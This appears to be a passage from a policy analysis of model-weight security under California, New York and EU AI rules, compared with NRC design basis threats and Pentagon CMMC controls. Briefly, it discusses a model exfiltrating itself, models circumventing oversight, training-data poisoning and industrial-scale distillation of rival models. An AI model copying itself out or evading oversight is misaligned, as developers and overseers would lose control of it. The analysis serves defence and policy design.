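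Signing also gives providers legal certainty that others lack, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. These advantages have mattered more since enforcement began in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that for the first year, providers had to comply but the Commission could not yet demand information or order a recall.

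### Where a firmer meaning could come from

The Code leaves several ways to make "adequate" more definite without amending the Act. The most formal is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 55, a provider that complies with one is presumed to meet the duties it covers. The Code's first and third drafts both described it as a bridge until such standards exist. If a harmonised standard adopted SL3 or another attacker tier, a provider that complied could rely on that compliance instead of arguing that its protection was adequate. A provider below that tier would have to show adequacy in some other way.

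The AI Office could also issue guidance, which the chapter's recitals require signatories to read together with the Code. For example, it could specify that a Security Goal should include the attacker's approximate budget and staff, or that the AI Office assumes state services will target the most capable models. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently, and it could compare which attackers each company's Security Goal covers.

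Measure 7.3 refers to "other relevant guidance", with the RAND report only as an example, so a provider or the AI Office could also use the SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026 or RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights. Both keep the attacker classes that the Code's third draft relied on. Neither is binding under the AI Act, and the SL5 draft addresses a far stronger attacker than the non-state adversaries that the Code's second and third drafts focused on.

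Finally, the Commission could revise the Code. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. That would put the first review in mid-2027, after the AI Office had read roughly two years of Security Goals and could see whether providers had chosen SL3 without being required to.

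## Laws that do say which attacker to stop

Two older American regimes specify the attackers to defend against, whereas the EU's Code of Practice leaves that choice to each provider. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and other nuclear sites, describes an armed force that a site's defences must defeat. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has extra security controls for contractors that advanced persistent threats (APTs) are likely to target. In December 2025 Congress told the department to write security rules for AI, including for model weights.

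### The design basis threat

The attacker that a nuclear site must be able to defeat is its design basis threat. One version covers sabotage that could release radiation, and a nearly identical one covers theft of material that could go into a bomb. According to eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, the government's online copy of the rule as it stood in July 2026, a site must expect an assault, an attack by stealth or a deception by a force with:

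- well-trained and dedicated people, including some with military skills, who are willing to kill or die and know enough to find the equipment or location they need;
- help from a knowledgeable insider, who may only pass on information or may disable alarms and join the fighting;
- automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy;
- explosives and incapacitating agents that people can carry;
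- land and water vehicles to bring people and equipment close to the target.

The force may come as one group through one entrance, or as several groups and individuals through different ones, so defending a single entrance well is not enough to comply. The site must also prepare for an internal threat, a land vehicle bomb, a boat bomb and a cyber attack. The rule exempts some sites from parts of this. For example, a reactor operator that stores spent fuel under a general licence doesn't have to plan for a boat bomb where the fuel is stored.

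The theft version applies to what the NRC calls a formula quantity of material. An operator has a formula quantity if the grams of uranium-235 in its highly enriched uranium, plus 2.5 times its combined grams of plutonium and uranium-233, total 5,000 or more. Two kilograms of plutonium alone are enough. The AI laws also use a number, the amount of computing used in training, to decide which models they cover, but they don't say which attacker the developers of those models must stop.

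### What the NRC keeps secret

The public rule doesn't give the number of attackers, the size of the bombs or the exact weapons. The NRC puts these details in documents that only people with authorisation and a need to know may read, and calls the public rule a general description of the attacker's attributes.

An operator needs the secret figures to build its defenses. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's weight, so a vehicle barrier must stand about twice as far from the reactor to protect it from a bomb eight times as heavy. There is good reason to keep the weight secret, because an attacker who knew it could bring a bigger bomb.

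The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the specified attacker is strong enough, and for a long time it was not. In the 1990s, according to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, the design basis threat was three attackers helped by one insider who only gave them information. It had barely changed since the 1970s, when the conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy. The main addition was a vehicle bomb, in 1994. The attacks of 11 September 2001 involved far more people than the design basis threat assumed, with nineteen hijackers in four teams.

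In 2003 the NRC ordered operators to prepare for a stronger attacker, and in March 2007 it revised the public rule with *Design Basis Threat* (2007). According to the same article, plants had become better protected against ground assaults, but outsiders could not be sure the protection was sufficient. The NRC says it reviews the threat regularly, but the record up to 2001 shows that a regulator can review an attacker standard for two decades without keeping it realistic.

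### Mock attacks

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to test a plant's guards at least once every three years by staging mock attacks on the site. The attackers use weapons that fire blanks and laser pulses, and they try to reach and simulate destroying enough equipment to cause a release of radiation. NRC inspectors judge the result, and the agency must make the operator correct serious weaknesses. The plant is told about the exercise in advance, partly to keep anyone from mistaking it for a real attack, so the exercise measures how guards perform when they are prepared.

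These exercises depend on the description of the attacker. If the rule required only "adequate" security, an operator whose guards lost could object that the mock force was unrealistically strong, and the NRC would have no agreed standard for judging the objection. Because the NRC defines the attacker beforehand, a loss shows a weakness that the site must repair.

### Where the operator's duty ends

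Under a separate NRC rule, reactor operators don't have to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. The NRC has described the design basis threat as the largest attack that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to repel. The police, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies are responsible for stopping anything larger. This standard therefore also depends on what is reasonable, but the NRC decides that before an attack and gives all similar sites the same answer.

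The 2007 rule covers attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. The NRC left the job of stopping aircraft to the military and aviation authorities, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009. Operators must still prepare to limit the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) reports that another 2009 rule requires them to have procedures for specific aircraft threats and strategies for dealing with the resulting fires.

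None of the AI laws specifies whether the developer or the government is responsible for stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights. A rule like the NRC's would protect a developer from blame for failing to stop a state. It would also leave defense against the most dangerous thieves to a government that has no duty to help under these laws.

### A cyber attacker without attributes

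The public nuclear rule is much less specific about hackers than about gunmen. It describes the online attacker only as "a cyber attack", with nothing about skill, time or money. Another section, also from 2009, requires operators to ensure that important computer systems are "adequately protected" against cyber attacks up to the design basis threat, under a plan that the NRC must approve. So the rule's public text is about as open-ended as Article 55 of the AI Act on the kind of attack most likely to be used to steal a developer's weights.

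This is easier for nuclear operators than it would be for AI developers. Nuclear operators can cut their safety systems off from the internet, so that even a very skilled hacker has no direct route in. A developer that sells access to its model has to connect the servers that hold the weights, at least indirectly, to customers all over the world, so how well its defences work depends much more on who is attacking.

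### Controls against APTs in defence contracts

Defence contractors hold a great deal of sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings of weapon parts. The US Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets three levels of protection for it. Under the programme's rule, reprinted in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), Level 1 has 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, a NIST catalogue for companies that hold government information, and Level 3 adds 24 from a supplement, SP 800-172.

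The latest revision of NIST's supplement, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), is meant to protect information tied to critical programmes or high-value assets from advanced persistent threats (APTs). The CMMC rule uses NIST's full definition of an APT, including the sentence on persistence that SB 1047 left out.

To help explain the controls, the table pairs some things an APT might do with requirements from the CMMC rule and from the list in McDermott Will & Emery's *CMMC Level 3* (2024).

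| What an APT might do | What Level 3 adds |
|---|---|
| Stay hidden in the network for months | Searches for intruders that existing controls have missed |
| Strike at night or during a holiday | A security operations centre that runs around the clock, and a response team that can deploy within 24 hours |
| Get in through a supplier | A plan for supply-chain risks, with an update at least once a year |
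| Use an employee's own laptop | Access only from devices that the organisation owns or issues |
| Recruit or blackmail an employee | Protection of systems when damaging information emerges about someone with access |

Several of these controls are designed for an attacker who will get past the first defences. A company that worries only about opportunists can concentrate on keeping them out, because they usually move on to an easier target. An APT keeps trying, so the company also needs people to look for it inside the network. The requirement to hunt for threats makes little sense unless the company faces this kind of attacker.

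Level 3 still doesn't set an attacker tier, because NIST's definition of an APT gives no figures. Assessors decide whether a contractor has met each of the 24 requirements, not whether its defences would keep out an APT. The contractor must test those defences with simulated attacks at least once a year, but the requirement doesn't specify how skilled the testers must be. A contractor that met all 24 requirements would have complied with the rule even if a foreign intelligence service stole its data.

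### Who certifies a contractor

The assessment gets stricter with each level. At Level 1 a contractor assesses itself. At Level 2 it either assesses itself or hires an accredited private assessor, depending on the contract. At Level 3 only the government's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center can certify it, and only after it has passed the private Level 2 assessment with a perfect score. If the center later finds that a contractor has fallen short, that finding overrides the certificate.

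The programme manager who buys the goods or services chooses the contractor's level, after weighing how critical the work is, how likely someone is to steal the information and how much harm the theft would do. Under SB 53 the developer makes the equivalent choice itself when it writes its framework.

Level 3 is not currently in use, though. Phase 1, which began in November 2025, relies mostly on self-assessment. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2, which was due in November, as the Department of War's *About CMMC* explains. Until the review ends, officials may not require Level 3 or private certification and must remove both from existing contracts, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements of Level 2 where these apply, and the government still does some assessments itself.

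The suspension is weak evidence against attacker standards, because the complaints were mainly about the cost of assessment. The Small Business Administration estimated that a small firm could pay about $593,800 for a certification that needs a private assessor, and there were too few assessors. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the department received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, more than half of which favoured the pause. Paying $593,800 would take about 0.1% of a year's revenue for a developer at SB 53's $500 million threshold. Protecting its weights from a state intelligence service would cost far more.

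The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wants the programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. That criticism is more relevant to AI, because an APT can wait years for a control to lapse after the assessors leave. In October the department's task force set out short- and medium-term steps for the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

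The CMMC rule refers to the February 2021 edition of SP 800-172, so the revision that NIST finished in May 2026 doesn't apply automatically. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) advises companies to plan for the new controls before the department adopts them. Until then, any agency can put them in a contract, but NIST doesn't expect an agency to choose them all.

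### What the 2026 defence act requires for AI

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, is the closest thing to an attacker standard for AI in federal law. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires (reprinted in AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The department must then write the framework's requirements into its procurement rules.

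One paragraph has the heading "Highly capable cyber threat actors", but its text uses "highly capable" to describe AI systems, not attackers. It requires the department to give priority to the most highly capable AI systems that may be "of highest interest to cyber threat actors", judging by risk assessments and threat reporting. The framework must reduce the risk from those attackers, but the section doesn't specify how strong they are.

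The section's strictest requirements must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government computers that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. The government has to defend these systems against foreign intelligence services, so the comparison implies a very strong attacker. Contractors can also look up at least part of what this level of protection involves, because the government has published standards for such systems. No state AI law and no part of Article 55 contains anything as definite.

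The section applies only to companies with contracts to develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. It protects the components of the AI systems the department acquires, including weights, source code, training data and details of the algorithms. A developer that sells the department a model would probably have to protect that model's weights on its own servers, but the section probably wouldn't cover a better model that the developer has just finished training and has not yet sold to the department. SB 53's security clause does cover that model, because it applies to unreleased weights.

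The section also requires the department to weigh the benefit of better security against the harm of slowing AI development. The framework must cover insiders, tampering and counterfeit parts as well as theft. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) argues that the standards could help against people who poison a model's training data so that the model later acts against its users' intentions.

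Congress set no deadline for the framework. It asked only for an update by 16 June 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* notes. By early December 2026 the department did not appear to have published a framework or changed its procurement rules. The suspension of CMMC makes the work harder, because the section requires the department to build on existing programmes such as CMMC as far as it can. CMMC grew out of a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and its first phase began almost six years later.

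Section 1512 of the act also requires a department-wide policy on AI security and a report to Congress that was due on 31 August 2026. According to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the report had to identify gaps in current practice and recommend any new powers the department needs. Section 6601 is the one that names a state as the attacker. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) summarises it as requiring the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states. Developers don't have to follow the guidance.

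### What the state AI laws lack

The table compares these regimes with the state laws on frontier AI in California and New York.

| Regime | Attacker in the public text | Who checks | What a company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear design basis threat | An armed force with listed attributes | NRC inspectors, including through mock attacks | Its licence |
| CMMC Level 3 (suspended) | An APT, as NIST defines it | Government assessors | Defence contracts |
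| Section 1513 (no framework yet) | Attackers interested in the most capable AI | Not yet settled | Defence contracts |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | "Internal or external parties" | No routine inspection of security | Money, through civil penalties |

The NRC and the Department of Defense can use classified reports about what hostile groups and states can do. The NRC can raise the secret figures when the intelligence changes and inform operators without alerting attackers. Contractors at Level 3 must use threat information from public or commercial sources and from any sources the department provides. California and New York have no comparable intelligence to pass on to developers.

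A state could set an attacker tier without access to classified information. RAND has published its five security levels, and a legislature could adopt one of them in a sentence. Classified information matters more afterwards, for judging whether the chosen attacker is still realistic. It would also help a developer predict which of its defences a particular foreign service is likely to attack first.

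The second difference is inspection. The NRC watches mock attacks, and the Pentagon's assessors can examine a contractor's systems. SB 53 provides for no comparable inspections. Illinois will require outside audits from 2027, but because the law sets no attacker tier, auditors can check only whether a company keeps its promises. The EU's AI Office can check more, because it can compare a signatory's security measures with the company's written Security Goal.

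The third difference is the power each authority has over the company. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it can run a reactor, and a defence contractor needs the required status before it can win certain work. A frontier developer needs no permission from California or New York to train a model, so those states mostly act after a violation, by suing for a penalty.

A licence, however, reaches every company in the industry, while a contract reaches only those that want the government's business. A developer could avoid section 1513 by not selling to the Pentagon. Under a contract, though, the government can pay for the security it demands, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline them.

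Congress is considering both approaches. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would direct the Secretary of Defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). Three broader proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These powers don't set an attacker tier, but an agency that can refuse a release is in much the same position as the NRC and could make protection against a stated attacker a condition of approval.

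## Which assets each law protects

The nuclear rules specify which attackers to stop and which assets to protect. Those assets are the equipment whose destruction would release radiation and the material that could go into a bomb. The AI laws don't specify an attacker, but each identifies something to secure. The protected assets range from one kind of file in the narrowest law to the model and the buildings that house it in the broadest.

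| Text | What the developer must secure | Harms in the security provision | Training methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The covered model and the derivatives it controls | Unauthorized access, misuse, unsafe changes after training | Not mentioned |
| RAISE Act, first text | Frontier models within its control | Unauthorized access or misuse that leads to critical harm | Not mentioned |
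| SB 53 and final RAISE Act | Unreleased model weights | Unauthorized modification or transfer | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 55 and recital 115 | The model and its physical infrastructure | Leaks, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattack, theft | The recital mentions algorithms and data sets |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, with most weight controls limited to "unreleased" parameters | Unauthorised release, unauthorised access, theft, sabotage | Checks of training data for tampering |

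### How the feared harm shapes the list

SB 1047 aimed at models that help cause mass casualties or very expensive damage. A thief could use a model to do that, as could someone who removed its safeguards or a paying customer who tricked it into helping with a weapon. The customer could do so without any files leaving the company. The bill's security clause, reprinted in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024), therefore covered the whole model and not just its weights.

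The ban on "unsafe post-training modifications" worried companies that publish their weights, since anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. In *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, the law firm Fenwick expected a significant effect on open models. The final version of the clause reduced that problem by covering only derivatives that the developer controls, which excludes copies that other people download and modify.

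SB 53 and the final RAISE Act aim at both theft of model weights ("transfer") and tampering with them ("modification"). "Modification" covers an employee who alters the weights so that the model writes flawed code for certain customers, even though he has stolen nothing. The term is less useful against someone who plants misleading documents in the training data, because the developer's own authorized training run then makes the harmful change to the weights, which is hard to call an unauthorized modification.

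A model might also copy itself out of the company's systems. That would be a transfer, but it is doubtful that a model counts as an "internal party". SB 53 addresses this danger more clearly in another provision, which requires a developer to describe how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight.

The glossary of the *Code of Practice* (2025) includes AI models among insider threats, along with disgruntled employees, senior managers and accidental leaks. The Code's security appendix therefore calls for sandboxes around models as well as background checks on staff.

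Measure 6.1, the rule on Security Goals, does not specify the outside attacker's capabilities, but the same glossary does. It defines "non-state external threats" as operations by roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major infrastructure but no initial access. This is almost exactly the outside attacker in RAND's SL3, though the final Code no longer uses that label. The glossary also defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so every signatory's Security Goal must cover this attacker. The AI Act itself sets no attacker tier, and the Code sets none for state attackers.

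### Whether "unreleased" covers a model on sale

Many leading models are available only through an interface. Customers send requests to servers that the developer runs or rents and receive answers, but never the weights. SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether its security clause still applies to the weights of such a model.

Under the narrow reading, release means launch, so the clause stops applying when the model goes on sale. Under the wide reading, weights remain unreleased until the developer gives them out. If a company finishes training a model in January, starts selling access in April and publishes the weights the following January, the clause applies for three months under the narrow reading and twelve under the wide one.

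The text considerably supports the wide reading. "Unreleased" describes the weights, not the model, and a developer can sell a model's answers without releasing its weights. The law, as reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which includes selling access through an interface. Legislators could have written "undeployed" if they had wanted the clause to end at launch.

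Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, listed the "inadvertent release" of model weights among its safety incidents, next to theft and escape, so there too "release" meant that the weights left the developer's control. Specialists also distinguish release from deployment. The essay *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) uses "release" for handing weights and code to someone else and "deployment" for running a system built on them. It notes that OpenAI has released few if any significant language models for many years, although it sells access to many.

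The best evidence for the narrow reading is in SB 53 itself. A developer that deploys a new model must publish a report containing "the release date of the frontier model". A company that sells only interface access must give this date too, so "release" here means launch. Everyday usage also blurs the difference between releasing a model's parameters and launching the model. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarised the Code's rules on "unreleased model parameters" as rules for "unreleased models", which most readers would take to mean models not yet on the market.

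This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reporting rule concerns the release of a model, while the security clause concerns the release of weights. The wide reading also gives "unreleased" a sensible purpose, which is to spare a company that publishes its weights from explaining how it prevents people from copying them.

In the EU's Code of Practice, "unreleased" parameters almost certainly include those of a model already on sale, provided the parameters themselves haven't been published. The Code requires signatories to protect a model until its parameters are "publicly available for download or securely deleted", and its controls for unreleased parameters include protection while the parameters are in use. If those controls ended at launch, the Code would still require security for a model on sale but drop most of the measures that provide it. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose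 AI Code of Practice* also applied "unreleased" to algorithmic insights and training code. Companies don't launch algorithmic insights as products, so the word there has to mean unpublished.

A California or New York court would not have to follow European usage, but it would have good reasons to reach the same result. The narrow reading would end the duty at launch, just as the risk of theft grows. A developer can keep the weights on a few machines before launch, but afterwards it may need copies on thousands of servers in several countries to handle customers' requests, which gives thieves more places to steal them from.

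Whether the law covers released models matters little if a developer's framework describes how it protects all its weights, because the developer would then have to follow those practices for models on sale as well. The ambiguity mainly helps a company that copies the statute's wording into its framework and later argues that a stolen model had already been released.

### Copies on other companies' machines

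Developers often rent servers from cloud companies, and some let business customers run a model on the customers' own equipment. SB 1047 covered derivatives "controlled by the developer" and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A copy on a rented server would probably have been covered if the developer decided who could use it, but a copy on a customer's equipment probably would not have been, unless the contract left the developer in charge of it. The first RAISE text used a similar test, "within the large developer's control", and defined it no more clearly.

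SB 1047 also had a gap for modified copies. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, far more than it costs to remove a model's refusals. Read literally, the definition therefore excluded a developer's own copy that had been cheaply altered and had no safeguards. A court could have avoided this result by treating the altered copy as a covered model itself, since its original training had already passed the threshold.

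SB 53 and the final RAISE Act don't mention control. Weights on a cloud company's server are still the developer's unreleased weights on the wide reading, and the cloud company's staff are "external parties". A framework that described security only at the developer's own offices would omit the place where most copies are. Copies that a customer holds are a harder case because giving weights to even one customer is a release under the essay's definition, while only public availability ends the duty under the Code's test.

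Article 55 protects the model's physical infrastructure, whoever owns it, so a provider that rents a data centre has to secure the model there through its contract with the owner. To help with this, the Code requires a registry of every device and location where parameters are stored. Under Recital 114, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, the duty applies whether a provider offers its model alone or inside a product.

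### Training methods and data

A competitor that learns how a developer trained its model can use the method to train its own models, including better ones later. It would still have to pay for the computing, so the method is worth less than the weights to someone who wants to use the model right away, but it may be worth more to a rival laboratory. RAND's July 2026 report is about protecting this kind of knowledge.

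None of the American texts in the table protects a developer's training recipe. SB 53's clause would not apply if an employee took the full recipe to a competitor but left the weights behind. Trade secret law might give the developer a claim against the employee, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to try to prevent the loss.

The EU came closer to protecting training methods. Recital 115 of the AI Act suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", but as ways to protect the model, so it only weakly supports a duty to protect training methods for their own sake. The security commitment in the third draft of the Code of Practice explicitly covered unreleased "associated assets", meaning any information critical to training the model, such as algorithmic insights, training data and training code. It applied the SL3 minimum to these assets.

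The final Code's security commitment no longer covers these assets, though the glossary still includes "associated assets" in its definition of the exfiltration of weights. The security appendix includes checks of training data for signs of tampering, which protect the model from sabotage but do not keep the data secret. A signatory could therefore meet all 25 objectives in the appendix while keeping its training code on poorly protected laptops.

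One reason to leave out training methods is that a legal duty to contain them could force companies to restrict what their researchers tell one another. Hundreds of employees may know parts of these methods, and many will change jobs. A law could still have covered training code and data, which are files a company can lock up much as it does its weights.

### The Code's exemption for weaker models

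The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, since a better one is free. The exemption lets signatories spend their security budgets on models whose capabilities a thief could not simply download.

In July 2025 the chairs who oversaw the Code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. In October 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, put the American lead over other countries at six to 12 months (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). His estimate compares countries, so it is only a rough guide to how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download,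 trail the best closed ones.

Seventeen months have passed since the chairs named their three examples, which is longer than Harrigan's upper estimate of the lag. By that estimate, all three models are probably weaker than the best open-weight model of December 2026, and their developers could stop applying the Code's security measures to them. If the lag stays the same, a closed model that leads the field in December 2026 will lose its protection between June and December 2027.

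The comparison is harder when a model has uneven abilities. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 80% on a hacking test, perhaps because its developer kept material on cyberattacks out of its training. A signatory's closed model scores 85% on the same test but is worse at everything else. The Code doesn't explain how to weigh one ability against the others, but its recitals call for interpretation in light of systemic risk. The better view is therefore that the closed model is not inferior, because a thief would gain a stronger hacking tool than the open-weight model.

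The glossary also narrows the exemption by requiring signatories to compare single versions of models. A signatory can't combine the best abilities of several public models and claim that together they surpass its own. It must also assess a version with extra hacking training separately from the ordinary version. A model that equals the best public one is still covered, because the exemption applies only to inferior models.

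Even when the comparison is easy, the exemption can expose information about protected models. Developers often carry design choices over from one generation to the next, so stealing an exempt model could help a competitor understand a protected one.

Only the Code contains this exemption. Article 55 has no equivalent, although a provider could argue that a low level of protection is adequate for an outdated model. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act have no equivalent either, so a large developer must describe how it secures the unreleased weights of its frontier models, regardless of the models' age.

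### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can acquire many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers and, where it can get them, the steps of reasoning. Developers call this distillation, and they routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It is contentious when a company does it to a rival's model against the rival's terms of use.

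In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI reported that six Chinese companies had been distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies counted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and they wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The companies got around regional restrictions through resellers and proxy services called "transfer stations".

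The weight-security clause in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act doesn't cover copying a model from the answers its developer sells, because nobody transfers or modifies any weights. Even perfect weight security would not prevent this copying.

The broader texts give a regulator more grounds to act. A company that opens accounts under false identities to copy a model's abilities has arguably gained "unauthorized access" to the model, which SB 1047 required developers to prevent. The first RAISE text also covered unauthorized access, but only where it led to critical harm, so the state would have had to link the copied abilities to deaths or very large damage. That text counted some distilled models as frontier models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. This provision put duties on a large developer that made such a copy but did not require the original developer to prevent the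 copying.

Article 55 probably protects the widest range of assets, because recital 115 mentions both unauthorised access and model theft. But the controls in the Code's appendix protect a model's parameters, not its answers. The appendix limits the rate of output to stop someone from extracting the weights through an interface. A limit strict enough to prevent distillation would have to restrict ordinary conversation, and the appendix includes no such limit.

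A duty to prevent distillation is hard to write because each question from a copier may look like one from an ordinary customer. The three agencies recommend watching for patterns such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Legitimate customers wrongly suspected of copying would also get these worse answers. The bill that Harrigan sponsors with George Whitesides, a Democrat from California, would have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open models depend on.

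Harrigan believes that distillation lets rivals keep up with American companies for 5 to 10% of what those companies spend. If a rival publishes the weights of a model it trained this way, the Code exempts every signatory's weaker models from its security commitment sooner, including those of the company whose model the rival copied.

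## Why legislators left attacker capability out

California's legislators and their staff explained on the record why they avoided technical standards in general, but not why they didn't specify how capable an attacker developers must defend against. The committee analyses of SB 1047 and SB 53 cover disputes over which companies to regulate, how much developers should publish and who should check them, but they record no debate over an attacker tier such as RAND's SL3. New York's governor complained that the RAISE Act wasn't specific enough, which is a reason to add a tier.

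The glossary of the EU Code of Practice still gives figures for a non-state attacker, but the drafters dropped the rule on state attackers and have not published a reason. Most explanations for this omission, or for legislators elsewhere leaving out attacker capability, are therefore inferences from the texts and from what companies lobbied for.

### Stated in California: the field was changing too fast

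Wiener left the guidance in SB 1047 open-ended because the field was changing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), agreed that it was "inherently difficult" to fix exact protocols for such a technology. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked the state to wait until the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body within NIST, had finished its work, and only then consider tying safety and security protocols to the institute's standards.

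Developers made related arguments in letters about the bill. Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that safety methods were still being researched, so a state agency might well be wrong about what works. It wanted the law to punish companies for catastrophes instead of enforcing detailed requirements beforehand. Meta objected that the bill relied on standards that did not exist. In his veto message that September, Newsom wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

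These arguments apply better to testing AI models than to protecting their weights. In 2024, researchers were still inventing ways to measure whether a model could help build a weapon, but companies already had decades of experience protecting valuable files from theft.

The Chamber's coalition also complained that SB 1047 was too vague, because nobody knew what would count as an industry best practice. A year later it complained that the disclosures in SB 53 were "far too specific". The two complaints are compatible, since SB 1047 would have required developers to follow guidance that did not exist yet, while SB 53 required them to publish what they were doing. But legislators had met opposition to both a vague duty and a detailed disclosure, and the clause they enacted requires no particular level of protection and little detail.

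### Stated in California: disclosure should come first

The working group that Newsom convened after the veto made the fullest case for a disclosure law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and compared this with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. If companies have to publish their risks and safeguards, officials can base later rules on evidence, and a company with unusually weak safeguards attracts scrutiny. According to the report, this would produce a "race to the top".

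The argument for leaving attacker capability out responds to what *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing, calls the evidence dilemma. Rules based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, but a state that waits for better evidence may act too late. A disclosure law is a compromise because it imposes a modest duty now and gathers information for a stricter one. On this reasoning, an attacker standard should wait until legislators have seen what developers do.

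The compromise works only if the disclosures are informative and somebody uses them. Chayes and colleagues wanted independent verification as well as publication, because companies can mislead the public about evidence that already exists. SB 53 adopted their advice on publication, but the Assembly removed the independent audits from the bill before the final vote. The law also does not assign any agency to turn developers' security disclosures into a standard.

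The Chamber's coalition made one objection specifically about security. It compared a detailed public description of how a company protects its weights to a bank posting the location of its cameras, its guards' procedures and when it empties the vault. It also quoted the working group's own advice that companies be careful about disclosing concrete vulnerabilities. SB 53 already let developers redact anything that would endanger their cybersecurity, but the Assembly still removed the words "in specific detail".

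The bank comparison is a good argument against publishing security controls, but it doesn't apply to an attacker tier, because stating which level of attacker a developer must withstand doesn't reveal the controls it uses.

With Wiener's agreement, the same committee amended SB 53 to require each developer to publish the point at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous. Each developer chooses its own threshold, but outside experts can test a model against it and check the developer's report. Legislators could likewise have required each developer to state the strongest attacker it plans to defend against. The analysis gives no reason for treating the two differently. One likely reason is that the committee was building on what companies already did. It described capability thresholds as "ubiquitous" in the industry and quoted examples from Google and OpenAI, whereas few companies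 had published an attacker tier.

### Stated in Europe: the draft was too prescriptive

Lobbying on the EU Code focused much more on security controls than on attackers. The second draft, of December 2024, was twice as long as the first and much more detailed, according to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The drafters asked for comments by 15 January 2025 and warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that significant changes were likely.

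*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a response in the German parliament's lobby register, calls the security measures "overly prescriptive", including those on how providers must protect stored weights. The register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), names Microsoft's German subsidiary as the sender. Microsoft sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on 10 February, almost four weeks after the comment deadline, so it was also seeking influence through a member state.

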